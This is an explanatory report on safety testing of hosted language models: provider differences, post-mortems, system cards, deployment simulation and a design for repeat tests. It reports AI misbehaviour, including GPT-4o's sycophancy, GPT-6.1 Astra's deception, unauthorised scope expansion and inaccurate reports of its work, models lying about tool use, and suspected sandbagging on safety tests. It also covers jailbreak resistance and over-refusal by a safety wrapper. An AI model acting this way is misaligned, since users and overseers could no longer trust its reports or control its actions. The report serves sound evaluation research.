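A tester can also reach a different system by calling the same model through another company. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven gave a significantly different distribution of answers: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All those at Azure, Anyscale, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. (Percy Liang, one of the three authors, is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the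 results before publication.)

Some differences were large. By the test's distance measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Results also depended on the prompts, as three of the eleven endpoints passed when they continued Wikipedia text and failed only on programming tasks or general instructions.

Gao and colleagues could not determine what caused the differences, though the causes might include quantisation, a watermark or an error in the sampling settings. A difference in distribution also does not necessarily mean a difference in quality. The distance between two providers explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. These tests did not measure safety, but quantisation can make a model refuse more or less often, so a safety result from one host may not hold at another.

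*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, provides more direct evidence. They sent 1,118 sensitive questions and statements, in 13 languages, to 15 models from 12 countries. They also compared DeepSeek through its API with a copy they ran themselves. The local copy gave evasive or partial answers 15.2 percent more often than the API. This is a relative difference, so if the API's rate were 20 percent, the local copy's would be about 23 percent.

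The direction of the gap is surprising, since one would expect a hosted service to add restrictions. A system prompt, a different numerical precision or a slightly different version could each produce a gap of this size. The result suggests that a downloaded copy is not a reliable stand-in for the hosted model, even when both have the same name.

The answer may also depend on where the request comes from. Lipphardt and colleagues used VPN servers to simulate different locations and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements at a rate 74 percent higher, in relative terms, for requests from India than for those from Brazil. A tester who moves to another country, or whose cloud provider moves the test script to another region, could therefore mistake the effect of location for a change in the model.

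### What providers document

Public documentation could answer many of these questions but rarely does. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at ICML in 2026, checked whether the documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies gave the exact version of the model that underwent the safety evaluation, an API identifier for the version answering, and an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. No provider supplied all three. The finding covers only what providers publish, and some may well keep complete internal records.

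The paper also reports four small probes of deployed systems. They covered safe redirection without an explicit refusal, differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and repeated requests under deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four. The paper presents the probes as illustrations and does not attribute the variation to any mechanism, because no public information links the served systems to a particular evaluated version.

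Ristea and Mavroudis propose a remedy called attestation. The provider would run the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings it has loaded. Any change to the weights or settings would produce a different record, which an outsider could check without seeing the weights. Providers would have to install the hardware and manage the signing keys, and attestation would still not show whether a change had made the model less safe.

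## What developers' own reports can attribute

Outside monitoring can show that a service has changed but rarely why. Developers hold the weights, the settings and the logs, and they can restore an old version to see whether a problem disappears. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published accounts that name the causes of eight faults in their products:

| Product | Fault | Time live |
|---|---|---|
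| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Post-training favoured agreeable answers | About 5 days |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | A code update restored discarded instructions | 16 hours |
| Claude, August 2025 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | 30 days to the first repair, 44 to the last |
| Claude, August 2025 | Unlikely tokens became likely | 8 days |
| Claude, August 2025 | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared | 10 to 18 days |
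| Claude Code, March 2026 | Lower default reasoning effort | 34 days |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | A bug deleted earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | A system prompt limited the length of answers | 4 days |

None of these changes came with a new model name, and only the GPT-4o change involved new weights. Updates in general may involve new weights more or less often, since these are only the faults that the companies chose to explain.

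### A training fault

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to post-training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

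Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If user approval makes up 30 percent of the reward, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the user ratings, and it describes no such experiment.

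OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The new model did well on the other automated tests. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, as one would expect if it agreed with them. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about a day. A tester who ran one probe in ChatGPT on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday could have got three different results under the name GPT-4o, because the probe would have run on the new weights, then the new weights with a different system prompt, then the old weights.

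### Faults outside the weights

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on X. xAI attributed this to a code update that had added old instructions to Grok's prompt. An outsider might reasonably have blamed a new model, because Elon Musk had announced a better Grok a few days earlier. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts one at a time to see which of them mattered. They identified three instructions that led Grok to echo extremist users, including one to match the tone of the post and one to reply "just like a human".

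A copy of xAI's full statement on the website *Groks instructies* says that no other service using xAI's models was affected. If so, the same models behaved normally without the instructions, which supports xAI's explanation. But according to Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*, xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That claim is too strong. The instructions explain why Grok changed that night, but how far a model follows such instructions depends on its training, and another model might have ignored them.

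xAI says that it tests each new model alone and then connected to X, with its system prompt and tools. It does not explain why these checks missed the fault. Tests of a new model would not catch instructions that a later code update adds.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that year in Claude's serving stack. One was a routing error that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines. In a test of 200 single-turn probes, that would be one or two affected answers at first and 32 at the peak. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so a long scripted conversation could have run almost entirely on a faulty one.

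The fault that dropped the most probable token could matter more for safety probes. Anthropic's software looked for the most probable tokens with a fast, approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results. Engineers exposed this bug when they removed an older workaround that had hidden it. A model might normally begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 95 percent of the time. If the software discards the refusal's first token, the answer has to begin some other way. Anthropic's account covers answer quality in general and gives no refusal rates, so it is unknown whether this happened.

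Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bug could also appear on one request and not the next, depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The engineers never reproduced the token fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

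In 2026 the problem was in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API was unaffected, so a tester who used only the API would not have seen the problem. A tester who compared models in Claude Code could have been badly misled, because the default effort and the instructions changed along with the model. On 1 April, Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at medium effort by default. On 17 April, it ran the new Opus 4.7 at a much higher default effort, with a new instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

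Anthropic separated the effect of the instruction from that of the weights by removing lines of the prompt and testing both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On one test, the instruction lowered both models' scores by 3 percent, so the new weights cannot explain that drop. Anthropic had found no loss in weeks of testing before release because it had used a narrower set of tests.

Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, after internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users preferred better results to shorter waits. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It passed human and automated code review, and Anthropic's staff did not see it because of two unrelated experiments. A probe script that opens a new session each time would never have triggered it.

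User complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, but in 2026 its tests again did not reproduce the problem at first. Post-mortems are therefore probably biased towards faults that ordinary users notice. A change that made a model slightly more likely to reveal a system prompt would generate few complaints and might never lead to an investigation.

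### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic could distinguish the effects of the model from those of its safeguards without waiting for a fault. It offers the same model with different safeguards under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the weights are the same, a difference in failure rate would come from the safeguards or other systems around the model.

Repeating such a comparison after an update would also show which layer had changed. Suppose 200 harmful requests succeed 40 times on the less guarded product and 10 times on the other before an update. If the counts afterward are 40 and 4, the model complies as often as before, so the improvement comes from the safeguards. If they are 16 and 4, the safeguards still stop three quarters of what gets past the model, so the improvement comes from the weights. This reasoning assumes that the update doesn't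 change the less guarded product's own safeguards.

Outsiders could use the comparison only if Anthropic published results for both products on the same requests and said how it counted answers from a fallback model.

### System cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model's tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, gives scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 on difficult prompts, taken from past conversations in which a model had misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), set these scores beside the rates of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT use. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-5.2 and the second for GPT-5.4:

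| Type of harm | Unsafe answers to difficult prompts (%) | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7 → 0.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.7 → 1.3 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1 → 2.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Violence | 9.1 → 16.9 | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Hate | 2.1 → 5.7 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

The card's test correctly showed better results on non-violent wrongdoing and worse results on violence, but greatly exaggerated both changes. It gave the wrong direction for violent wrongdoing. On extremism, neither model failed any test prompt, but the failure rate in actual use rose more than fivefold. A system card can therefore report a real difference on its own test set and still poorly predict how much users' experience will change.

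Scores from different cards may not be comparable. OpenAI changed its graders after GPT-5's release, so the GPT-5 scores had to be recalculated before Williams and colleagues could compare them with those of later models.

OpenAI offers explanations for some of the differences between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol 59 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the improvement to new training techniques. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier testing. If the 91.5 percent includes such attacks, it overstates Astra's resistance to new ones.

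For broader alignment, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for Astra credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't estimate how much each change contributed. The test suite is also new, so older cards contain no scores on it. OpenAI can run an earlier model on the new suite, but it alone chooses which old tests to keep reporting.

According to the same overview, OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An outside tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account might well be flagged, and would then be measuring a stricter system than most users get.

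Astra did worse than Sol on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI attributes little or none of this loss to a new technique called recurrent depth, but someone who reviewed the card on the forum LessWrong doubts this. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without a version of Astra that lacks the technique.

Developers' test results also depend on models not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI admits in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it would probably not detect a model that secretly did so, according to the newsletter Transformer. The newsletter also quotes Marcus Williams, first author on the deployment simulation study, as saying he was very worried that Astra does this on safety tasks it dislikes. The card does include alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation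 organisation, which provide a partial check on OpenAI's own tests.

### A release that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended, without asking, to go beyond the task the user had authorised.

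Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, giving up less often before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while having it push through obstacles. The improvement and the regression may therefore have had the same cause, but OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it made its decision. A developer needs only a reliable comparison with the previous model to stop a release, and can look for the cause afterwards.

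OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its system card, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The press accounts of that decision give no scores, so it is unclear how much of the regression OpenAI removed and how much it was willing to accept.

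GPT-6.2 had also become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and OpenAI responded by adjusting when the model refuses high-risk requests. That change may restore the pass rate on harmful probes but also make the model refuse more harmless requests. An outsider who tested only the released model could miss the regression.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose a way to estimate, before release, how often a model will misbehave. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. The resulting rate is the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

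This design holds the users' requests constant. If the old model answers the same messages in the same simulation, any difference beyond chance comes from the models. The simulation also looks much less like a test. A detector classed about 5 percent of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to reach here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2.

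Williams and colleagues had registered a formal comparison with the no-change forecast in advance. If a forecast gives a rate *p* and graders find *K* cases in *N* answers, its loss is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*))/*N*,

which is larger when the observed count is more surprising. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (*p* = 0.66). Three common categories dominate this average, and the simulation did very well on one of them. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its use of tools 198 times per 100,000 answers, up from 65 for GPT-5.2, and the actual figure was 207.

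The simulation was more useful for predicting large changes. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts from the system cards did so in 7. Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures and the study counted the tie as a wrong prediction. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

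The registered test against the difficult prompts also favoured the simulation (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation. After seeing the results, they found an error in their estimates, and correcting it weakened their case. They had also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

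The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main problem, a difference in how the simulation generated answers.

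Tool results remain difficult to reproduce because they depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools used by OpenAI's internal programming agents. A judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent when they gave the imitating model aids including the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls.

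They also found that many misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts during those periods, and users' requests may have changed too. A developer who compares one week of the old model with one week of the new could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

The method provides little information about rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. The main study left out API users, business accounts and conversations with attachments. None of its 20 categories covers leaks of system prompts or secrets.

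Outsiders can run a version of the simulation. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. To check such a forecast, an outsider would still need the misbehaviour rates from real use, which only the developer can measure.

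## Designing a repeat test that separates the model from its settings

Developers can restore an old model to find out what caused a change. Outside testers cannot, but while a provider still offers both the old and new versions, they can run them side by side and vary the settings themselves. The full procedure needs API access to both versions, though a tester without it can still reach some weaker conclusions.

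### Weights or product

The tester should first decide whether the question is about the model's weights or the whole product, because each needs a different comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether retraining made a model easier to attack should change only the model and hold the settings constant. A company deciding whether to upgrade its support chatbot should compare the current chatbot with the upgraded one, including any new instructions and filters. The new model may be easier to attack even though the upgraded chatbot is harder to attack, if a better filter more than makes up for the worse model.

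Ristea and Mavroudis divide a safety claim about a hosted model into two parts: that some configuration behaved a certain way when tested, and that people who later use the same model name reach that configuration. The first part can be true even if the second is false, so the question should also state which users, regions and dates the answer is meant to cover.

### The steps and the reasons for them

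1. Fix the probes, the judge and the scoring rule before the first run. A tester who chooses a scoring rule after reading the answers can often find one that shows a change and another that doesn't. The set should include harmless requests. In one round of tests, Khan and colleagues' safety wrapper eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe answers but raised its refusals of harmless agent tasks from 42.3 to 61.5 percent. For leakage probes, the tester should also put the same random marker string in the old and new system prompts and count how often it appears in the answers. Otherwise, changing the system prompt would also change the text that the model can leak.

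2. Record every setting, including those left at their defaults. Without this record, nobody can rebuild the old condition for the next round.

3. Keep some probes unpublished. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that knows an auditor's probes and tunes a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. The provider could learn the probes from public benchmarks or from its own request logs, so a probe is no longer fully private once the tester has sent it to a hosted model. Khan and colleagues kept 290 items out of every earlier stage of their work, and a tester can similarly hold back a fresh batch for each round. If failures fall sharply on the published probes but not on the fresh ones, the provider may have trained the model on the published wording.

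4. Run the old version again alongside the new one. This is the concurrent control. If the tester runs the old version in the morning and the new one in the evening, a server repair at noon could look like a difference between the versions. The tester should send each probe to both versions at nearly the same time, in random order, and preferably complete the test in one day. This isn't always possible with chat products. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the services and triggering bot detection. At that pace, running 200 probes five times on two versions would take 40 hours. Mixing the requests ensures that an update halfway through affects about the same number of runs on each version.

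5. Run each probe several times under every condition, each time in a new conversation. Repeated runs help to distinguish a probe whose result has changed from one whose result was always unstable. The tester should switch off any cache in the test software. Khan and colleagues' software reused saved answers when two conditions sent the model identical text, so those answers could not show any random variation between the conditions. In a chat product, it also helps to spread the runs over several accounts. Wang and colleagues did this and found no significant effect of the account.

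6. Score all the answers with the same judge, including the stored answers from earlier rounds. Otherwise, a stricter judge could look like a less safe model. The tester should also check a sample by hand under every condition. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the lowest-scoring runs, where scoring errors could do most damage. They reviewed 1,280 answers and agreed with their scoring program on 98.7 percent.

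7. Compare only the probes that have a score under both versions. Khan and colleagues' software once rejected an improved wrapper because a platform error had deleted one of its results. The old wrapper had 1 failure in 90 items and the new one had 1 in 89, which the software treated as an increase. They changed the rule to compare only shared items, and the wrapper passed.

The rule about shared items applies to technical errors but not to answers that a filter has blocked. Suppose an old version fails 12 of 200 probes. The new version has a filter that blocks 20 of the probes, including 8 of those 12, and the new version fails only the other 4. If the tester removes the blocked probes, each version has 4 failures in 180, and the update appears to have changed nothing, although failures of the whole system fell from 12 to 4. A test of the product should therefore count blocks as results,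 as Khan and colleagues did when they counted 59 requests blocked by the platform's filter as refusals. If the test is of the weights, a block gives no information, and the tester should report the number of blocks separately.

### What to record

The record should be detailed enough for another person to send the same requests. At minimum, it should contain the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
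| Model name sent, and model name returned | An alias may have moved, or a fallback model may have answered |
| Date, time, region and account tier | The provider may route or filter requests differently for different users |
| Full system prompt and conversation history | One added sentence can stop or cause a leak |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and answer length limit | Defaults change, and a short limit can cut off an answer before it fails |
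| Reasoning effort | It can affect refusals as much as a new version does |
| Tools and memory | The model may find an answer on the web or in an earlier conversation |
| Filter messages, stop reasons and errors | They distinguish a refusal by the model from a block or a technical fault |
| Versions of the test script and the judge | Either can change the score without any change in the model |

The tester should note beside each entry whether they set the value, only observed it, or could not see it. Wang and colleagues did much the same for the layers of a chat product.

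Ristea and Mavroudis describe reports from late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States responded, but it remains unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. A later test that found no such images could not show whether the fix had worked, because there was no identified version to compare it with.

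### The two-by-two design

When a new model arrives with new settings, testing the old combination against the new one cannot separate their effects. The tester needs to run both models under both sets of settings. The example below gives failure rates in percent and differences in percentage points:

| | Old settings | New settings | Effect of new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 3 | −1 |
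| New model | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Effect of new model | +5 | +2 | |

A before-and-after test compares the old model under the old settings (4 percent) with the new model under the new settings (5 percent). Many testers would see the 1-point rise and report that the update made little difference.

In the full table, the new model's failure rate is higher under both sets of settings, by 5 points under the old ones and 2 points under the new ones, for an average model effect of +3.5 points. The new settings lower the failure rate by 1 point for the old model and 4 points for the new one, for an average settings effect of −2.5 points. These averages add up to the observed rise of 1 point, so the new settings mask most of the increase caused by the new weights.

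The interaction is the difference between the two model effects, 2 − 5 = −3 points. It is negative because the new settings help the new model more than the old one. When an interaction is this large, the average model effect doesn't match the change any user sees. A developer who moves to the new model and keeps the old settings sees an increase of 5 points, while one who already uses the new settings sees an increase of 2. A report should therefore give all four rates as well as the averages.

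Khan and colleagues' results include a two-by-two comparison, but with models from two companies instead of two versions of one model. Their wrapper lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate from 3.1 percent to zero and raised GPT-5.3-Codex's from 4.5 to 5.4 percent, an interaction of 4 points. On the 290 reserved items, with a corrected judge, the same wrapper lowered Haiku's rate from 2.8 to 0.5 percent and Codex's from 2.3 to 1.9 percent, and the interaction shrank to 1.9 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the wrapper's opposite effects in the first test may have been chance.

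"Settings" can be a bundle of changes, such as a new system prompt with a higher reasoning effort. If the bundle has a large effect, the tester can vary its parts independently. Two models, two prompts and two levels of effort make eight combinations. Testing them all doesn't require eight times as many answers, because every answer helps estimate the average effect of the model, the prompt and the effort level.

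### The regression

A regression can estimate these effects from the individual results and allow for differences in difficulty between probes. Let *y* be 1 if an answer to probe *i* fails and 0 if it passes. Let *M* be 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and *S* be 0 for the old settings and 1 for the new ones. The regression is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*M* + β₂*S* + β₃*MS* + *u*ᵢ,

where *p* is the probability that *y* = 1, β₃ is the interaction, and *u*ᵢ is a random effect for each probe, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. A probe that defeats every model has a high *u*ᵢ.

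Wang and colleagues used a simpler version with *p* itself on the left, so their coefficients are differences in percentage points. In the example, that version gives β₀ = 4, β₁ = +5, β₂ = −1 and β₃ = −3. With this coding, β₁ is the model effect under the old settings. If the tester instead codes the old and new conditions as −½ and +½, β₁ and β₂ become average effects of +3.5 and −2.5, and β₃ stays at −3. Statistical software labels β₁ the same way under both codings, so a report should state which one it used.

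The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a new model raises the failure rate from 4 to 8 percent under the old settings and from 2 to 4 percent under the new ones. The interaction is −2 percentage points, but it is zero on a logarithmic scale because the rate doubles under both settings. Percentage points are usually easier to interpret, since they show how many more answers in a hundred would fail. When failure rates are very low, the logarithmic scale is safer because it cannot predict a rate below zero.

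The random effect *u*ᵢ lets probes differ in difficulty, but the new model still shifts every probe by the same amount on the chosen scale. If results worsen on some probes and improve on others, repeated runs will make the overall result look more certain than it is. The tester can add a second random effect that lets the model effect vary between probes, or resample whole probes, with all their runs, and recalculate the effect thousands of times.

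How far a conclusion extends also depends on what the tester allows to vary. Wang and colleagues estimated the average gap between APIs and chat products. A regression that let the gap differ between benchmarks gave a confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points, while resampling questions within their nine benchmarks gave 2.8 to 3.6. The narrower interval applies only to those nine benchmarks. Similarly, a model effect measured on one set of probes may be precise for that set but provide little information about other kinds of harm.

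### How many probes

The number of probes depends on the smallest effect that the tester wants to detect. For a 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *s*²/δ²,

where δ is the size of the effect and *s* is the standard deviation of that effect across probes. To estimate *s*, the tester can run a small pilot, calculate the effect for each probe separately, and measure how much it varies. For the average model effect, the figure for one probe is half the difference between its two new-model results and its two old-model results.

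The table applies this formula to the example. It assumes one run per combination and a correlation of 0.5 between any two results on the same probe:

| Effect to detect | Size in points | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average model effect | +3.5 | 170 |
| Average settings effect | −2.5 | 320 |
| Model effect under the new settings | +2 | 770 |
| Interaction | −3 | 870 |
| Before-and-after difference | +1 | 3,400 |

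Detecting the interaction takes about five times as many probes as detecting the average model effect, mainly because its standard error is almost twice as large. A tester with 200 probes could reasonably hope to detect the model effect but should not take a non-significant interaction as evidence that no interaction exists. With 1,000 probes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the before-and-after difference would run from about −0.3 to 2.3 points, so a before-and-after test would probably find no significant change. The interval for the average model effect would run from 2.5 to 4.5 points, which excludes zero.

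Small test sets are a common weakness. Khan and colleagues' 290 reserved items, for example, were too few to settle the comparison above. Adding new requests usually gives more information than rerunning or rewording old ones.

### Adding an earlier round

Suppose the tester also ran the old model with the old settings six months ago, when it failed 2 percent of the 1,000 probes. Today the same combination fails 4 percent. Neither the new model nor the new settings can have caused this rise, because the tester used the old model and old settings both times.

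Without a concurrent control, the tester would compare the old failure rate of 2 percent with today's 5 percent for the new model under the new settings. The tester would then report that the upgrade raised failures by 3 percentage points, even though 2 of those points also appear without the upgrade.

The increase from 20 to 40 failures is unlikely to be due to chance, so the tester should next check the judge by rescoring the stored answers from the first run. If today's judge marks 4 percent of them as failures, the judge accounts for the whole rise. If it marks 3 percent, it accounts for about half. If it still marks 2 percent, the model's answers have changed, perhaps because the provider changed a filter or the serving stack without changing the model's name, or because a web page the model consults has changed.

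Whatever the cause, the tester can still compare the four current rates with one another, since all four come from the same day and the same judge. They apply to the models as the provider serves them today. If the provider has changed the old model since the earlier round, the concurrent control is not quite the system the tester first measured, but it is still the right comparison for someone choosing between the two models now.

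### When part of the comparison is impossible

Once a provider retires the old snapshot, the tester has only the stored answers. Rescoring them shows the total difference between then and now, but not how much of it comes from the new weights. Running a third model in both rounds can help rule out some causes, and the best choice is an open-weight model on the tester's own computer. If its failure rate stays the same, the test script and judge have probably not changed in any way that matters, though changes at the provider remain possible. The tester can still measure how the settings affect the new model, which in the example is the fall from 9 to 5 percent. If the provider announces a retirement date, the tester should run all four combinations before then.

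Some settings, such as memory and routing, exist only in the product, so a tester cannot give them to an API model. Copying the known settings into API requests does not reliably reproduce the product's answers. If the product still offers both models, the tester can compare them there to measure the total effect of the change on users. An API test measures the effect of changing the model under API settings. The tester should report the two results separately, because the product and the API may run different weights. For example, if failures rise by 5 points through the API and by 1 point in the product, different weights may explain some or all of the 4-point gap.

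If the tester cannot see the filters or routing, a change in the failure rate shows only that the served system has changed. If results differ consistently between accounts with the same settings, routing or an account-level policy is a likely cause. If the probe results change but a change-detection test on neutral inputs finds nothing, a filter becomes more likely, although a small amount of retraining could have the same effect. Neither pattern shows how much of the change in the failure rate came from the weights.

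A setting may also be available on only one version. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not accept a custom temperature, so the cell for the new model under the old settings is empty. The tester can instead run the older model at a setting as close as possible to the new model's. In the example, the old model then scores 3 percent and the new one 5 percent, a model effect of +2 percentage points under the new settings. The tester cannot assume that the effect would be the same under the old settings. That assumption would put the missing rate at 4 + 2 = 6 percent, but the true rate is 9 percent.

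The reverse case is a setting that only the new version offers, such as an extra level of reasoning effort. The tester can compare both models under the old settings, then measure the effect of the extra level on the new model alone. Again, this doesn't show whether the setting would have affected the old model differently. Even when both versions offer "high" effort, it may involve much more reasoning on one than on the other, so the tester should also record how many tokens each used.

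### Fixed probes and fresh ones

Fixed probes make rounds comparable, but they can only detect failures the tester anticipated. Adaptive testing, in which a person or program changes its attack in response to each answer, is better at finding new failures. Khan and colleagues had a model rewrite requests that their wrapper had handled safely into harder ones, which they used only to develop the wrapper, not in the final test. In a later round they tried attacks with simply disguised wording, and the share that the wrapper's keyword rules recognised fell from 38.7 to 0.4 percent. A fixed set written in plain language would have missed this weakness.

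Adaptive test results are difficult to compare across versions because each version faces different attacks. Khan and colleagues cite SafeEvalAgent, a study in which measured safety kept falling as the tests grew harder. An unchanged model would probably show the same pattern, so a falling score in such a test is not evidence that a newer version is worse.

Selecting probes that succeeded on one version can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose many probes defeat the old and new versions 20 percent of the time each. An attacker tries each probe once on the new version and keeps those that succeed. The new version has failed all of these probes, but the old version will fail only about 20 percent of them. To avoid this error, the tester should discard the attacker's original runs and run every probe the attacker kept again on both versions. Even then, attacks developed against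 one version may work better on that version, so the attacker should develop a collection against each with equal effort, and the tester should run both collections on both versions.

A practical compromise is to keep most of the probe set fixed and replace a small part each round. The fixed part measures the change since the last round, and the new part shows whether the fixed part has become outdated. The new probes should differ in framing as well as content. Khan and colleagues point out that one of their fresh test sets had new content but reused the same jailbreak templates. The tester should run successful adaptive attacks on every version still available, then add them to the next round's fixed set.

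### What should trigger a repeat test

Running the full test after every small update would take too many resources. But Ristea and Mavroudis note that if auditors cannot tell whether a system has changed, they must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every use as a possible encounter with an untested system. Running a small set of probes regularly, and the full test only when there is a reason, would take fewer resources.

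The small set should consist of probes that sometimes fail and sometimes pass, since their results are the most likely to change. Fifty typical probes would be nearly useless for detecting a change, because a rise in the failure rate from 4 to 9 percent would add only two or three failures. Results from borderline probes don't show the overall failure rate, but a sudden change in them is a good reason to run the full test.

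Other good reasons to repeat the test are a new snapshot, an alias that now points to a different model, and a change to the system prompt, tools, filters, default effort or hosting company. A tester should also repeat it after a serious incident or when a change-detection method raises an alarm. A new judge requires rescoring the existing answers, but not necessarily collecting new ones.

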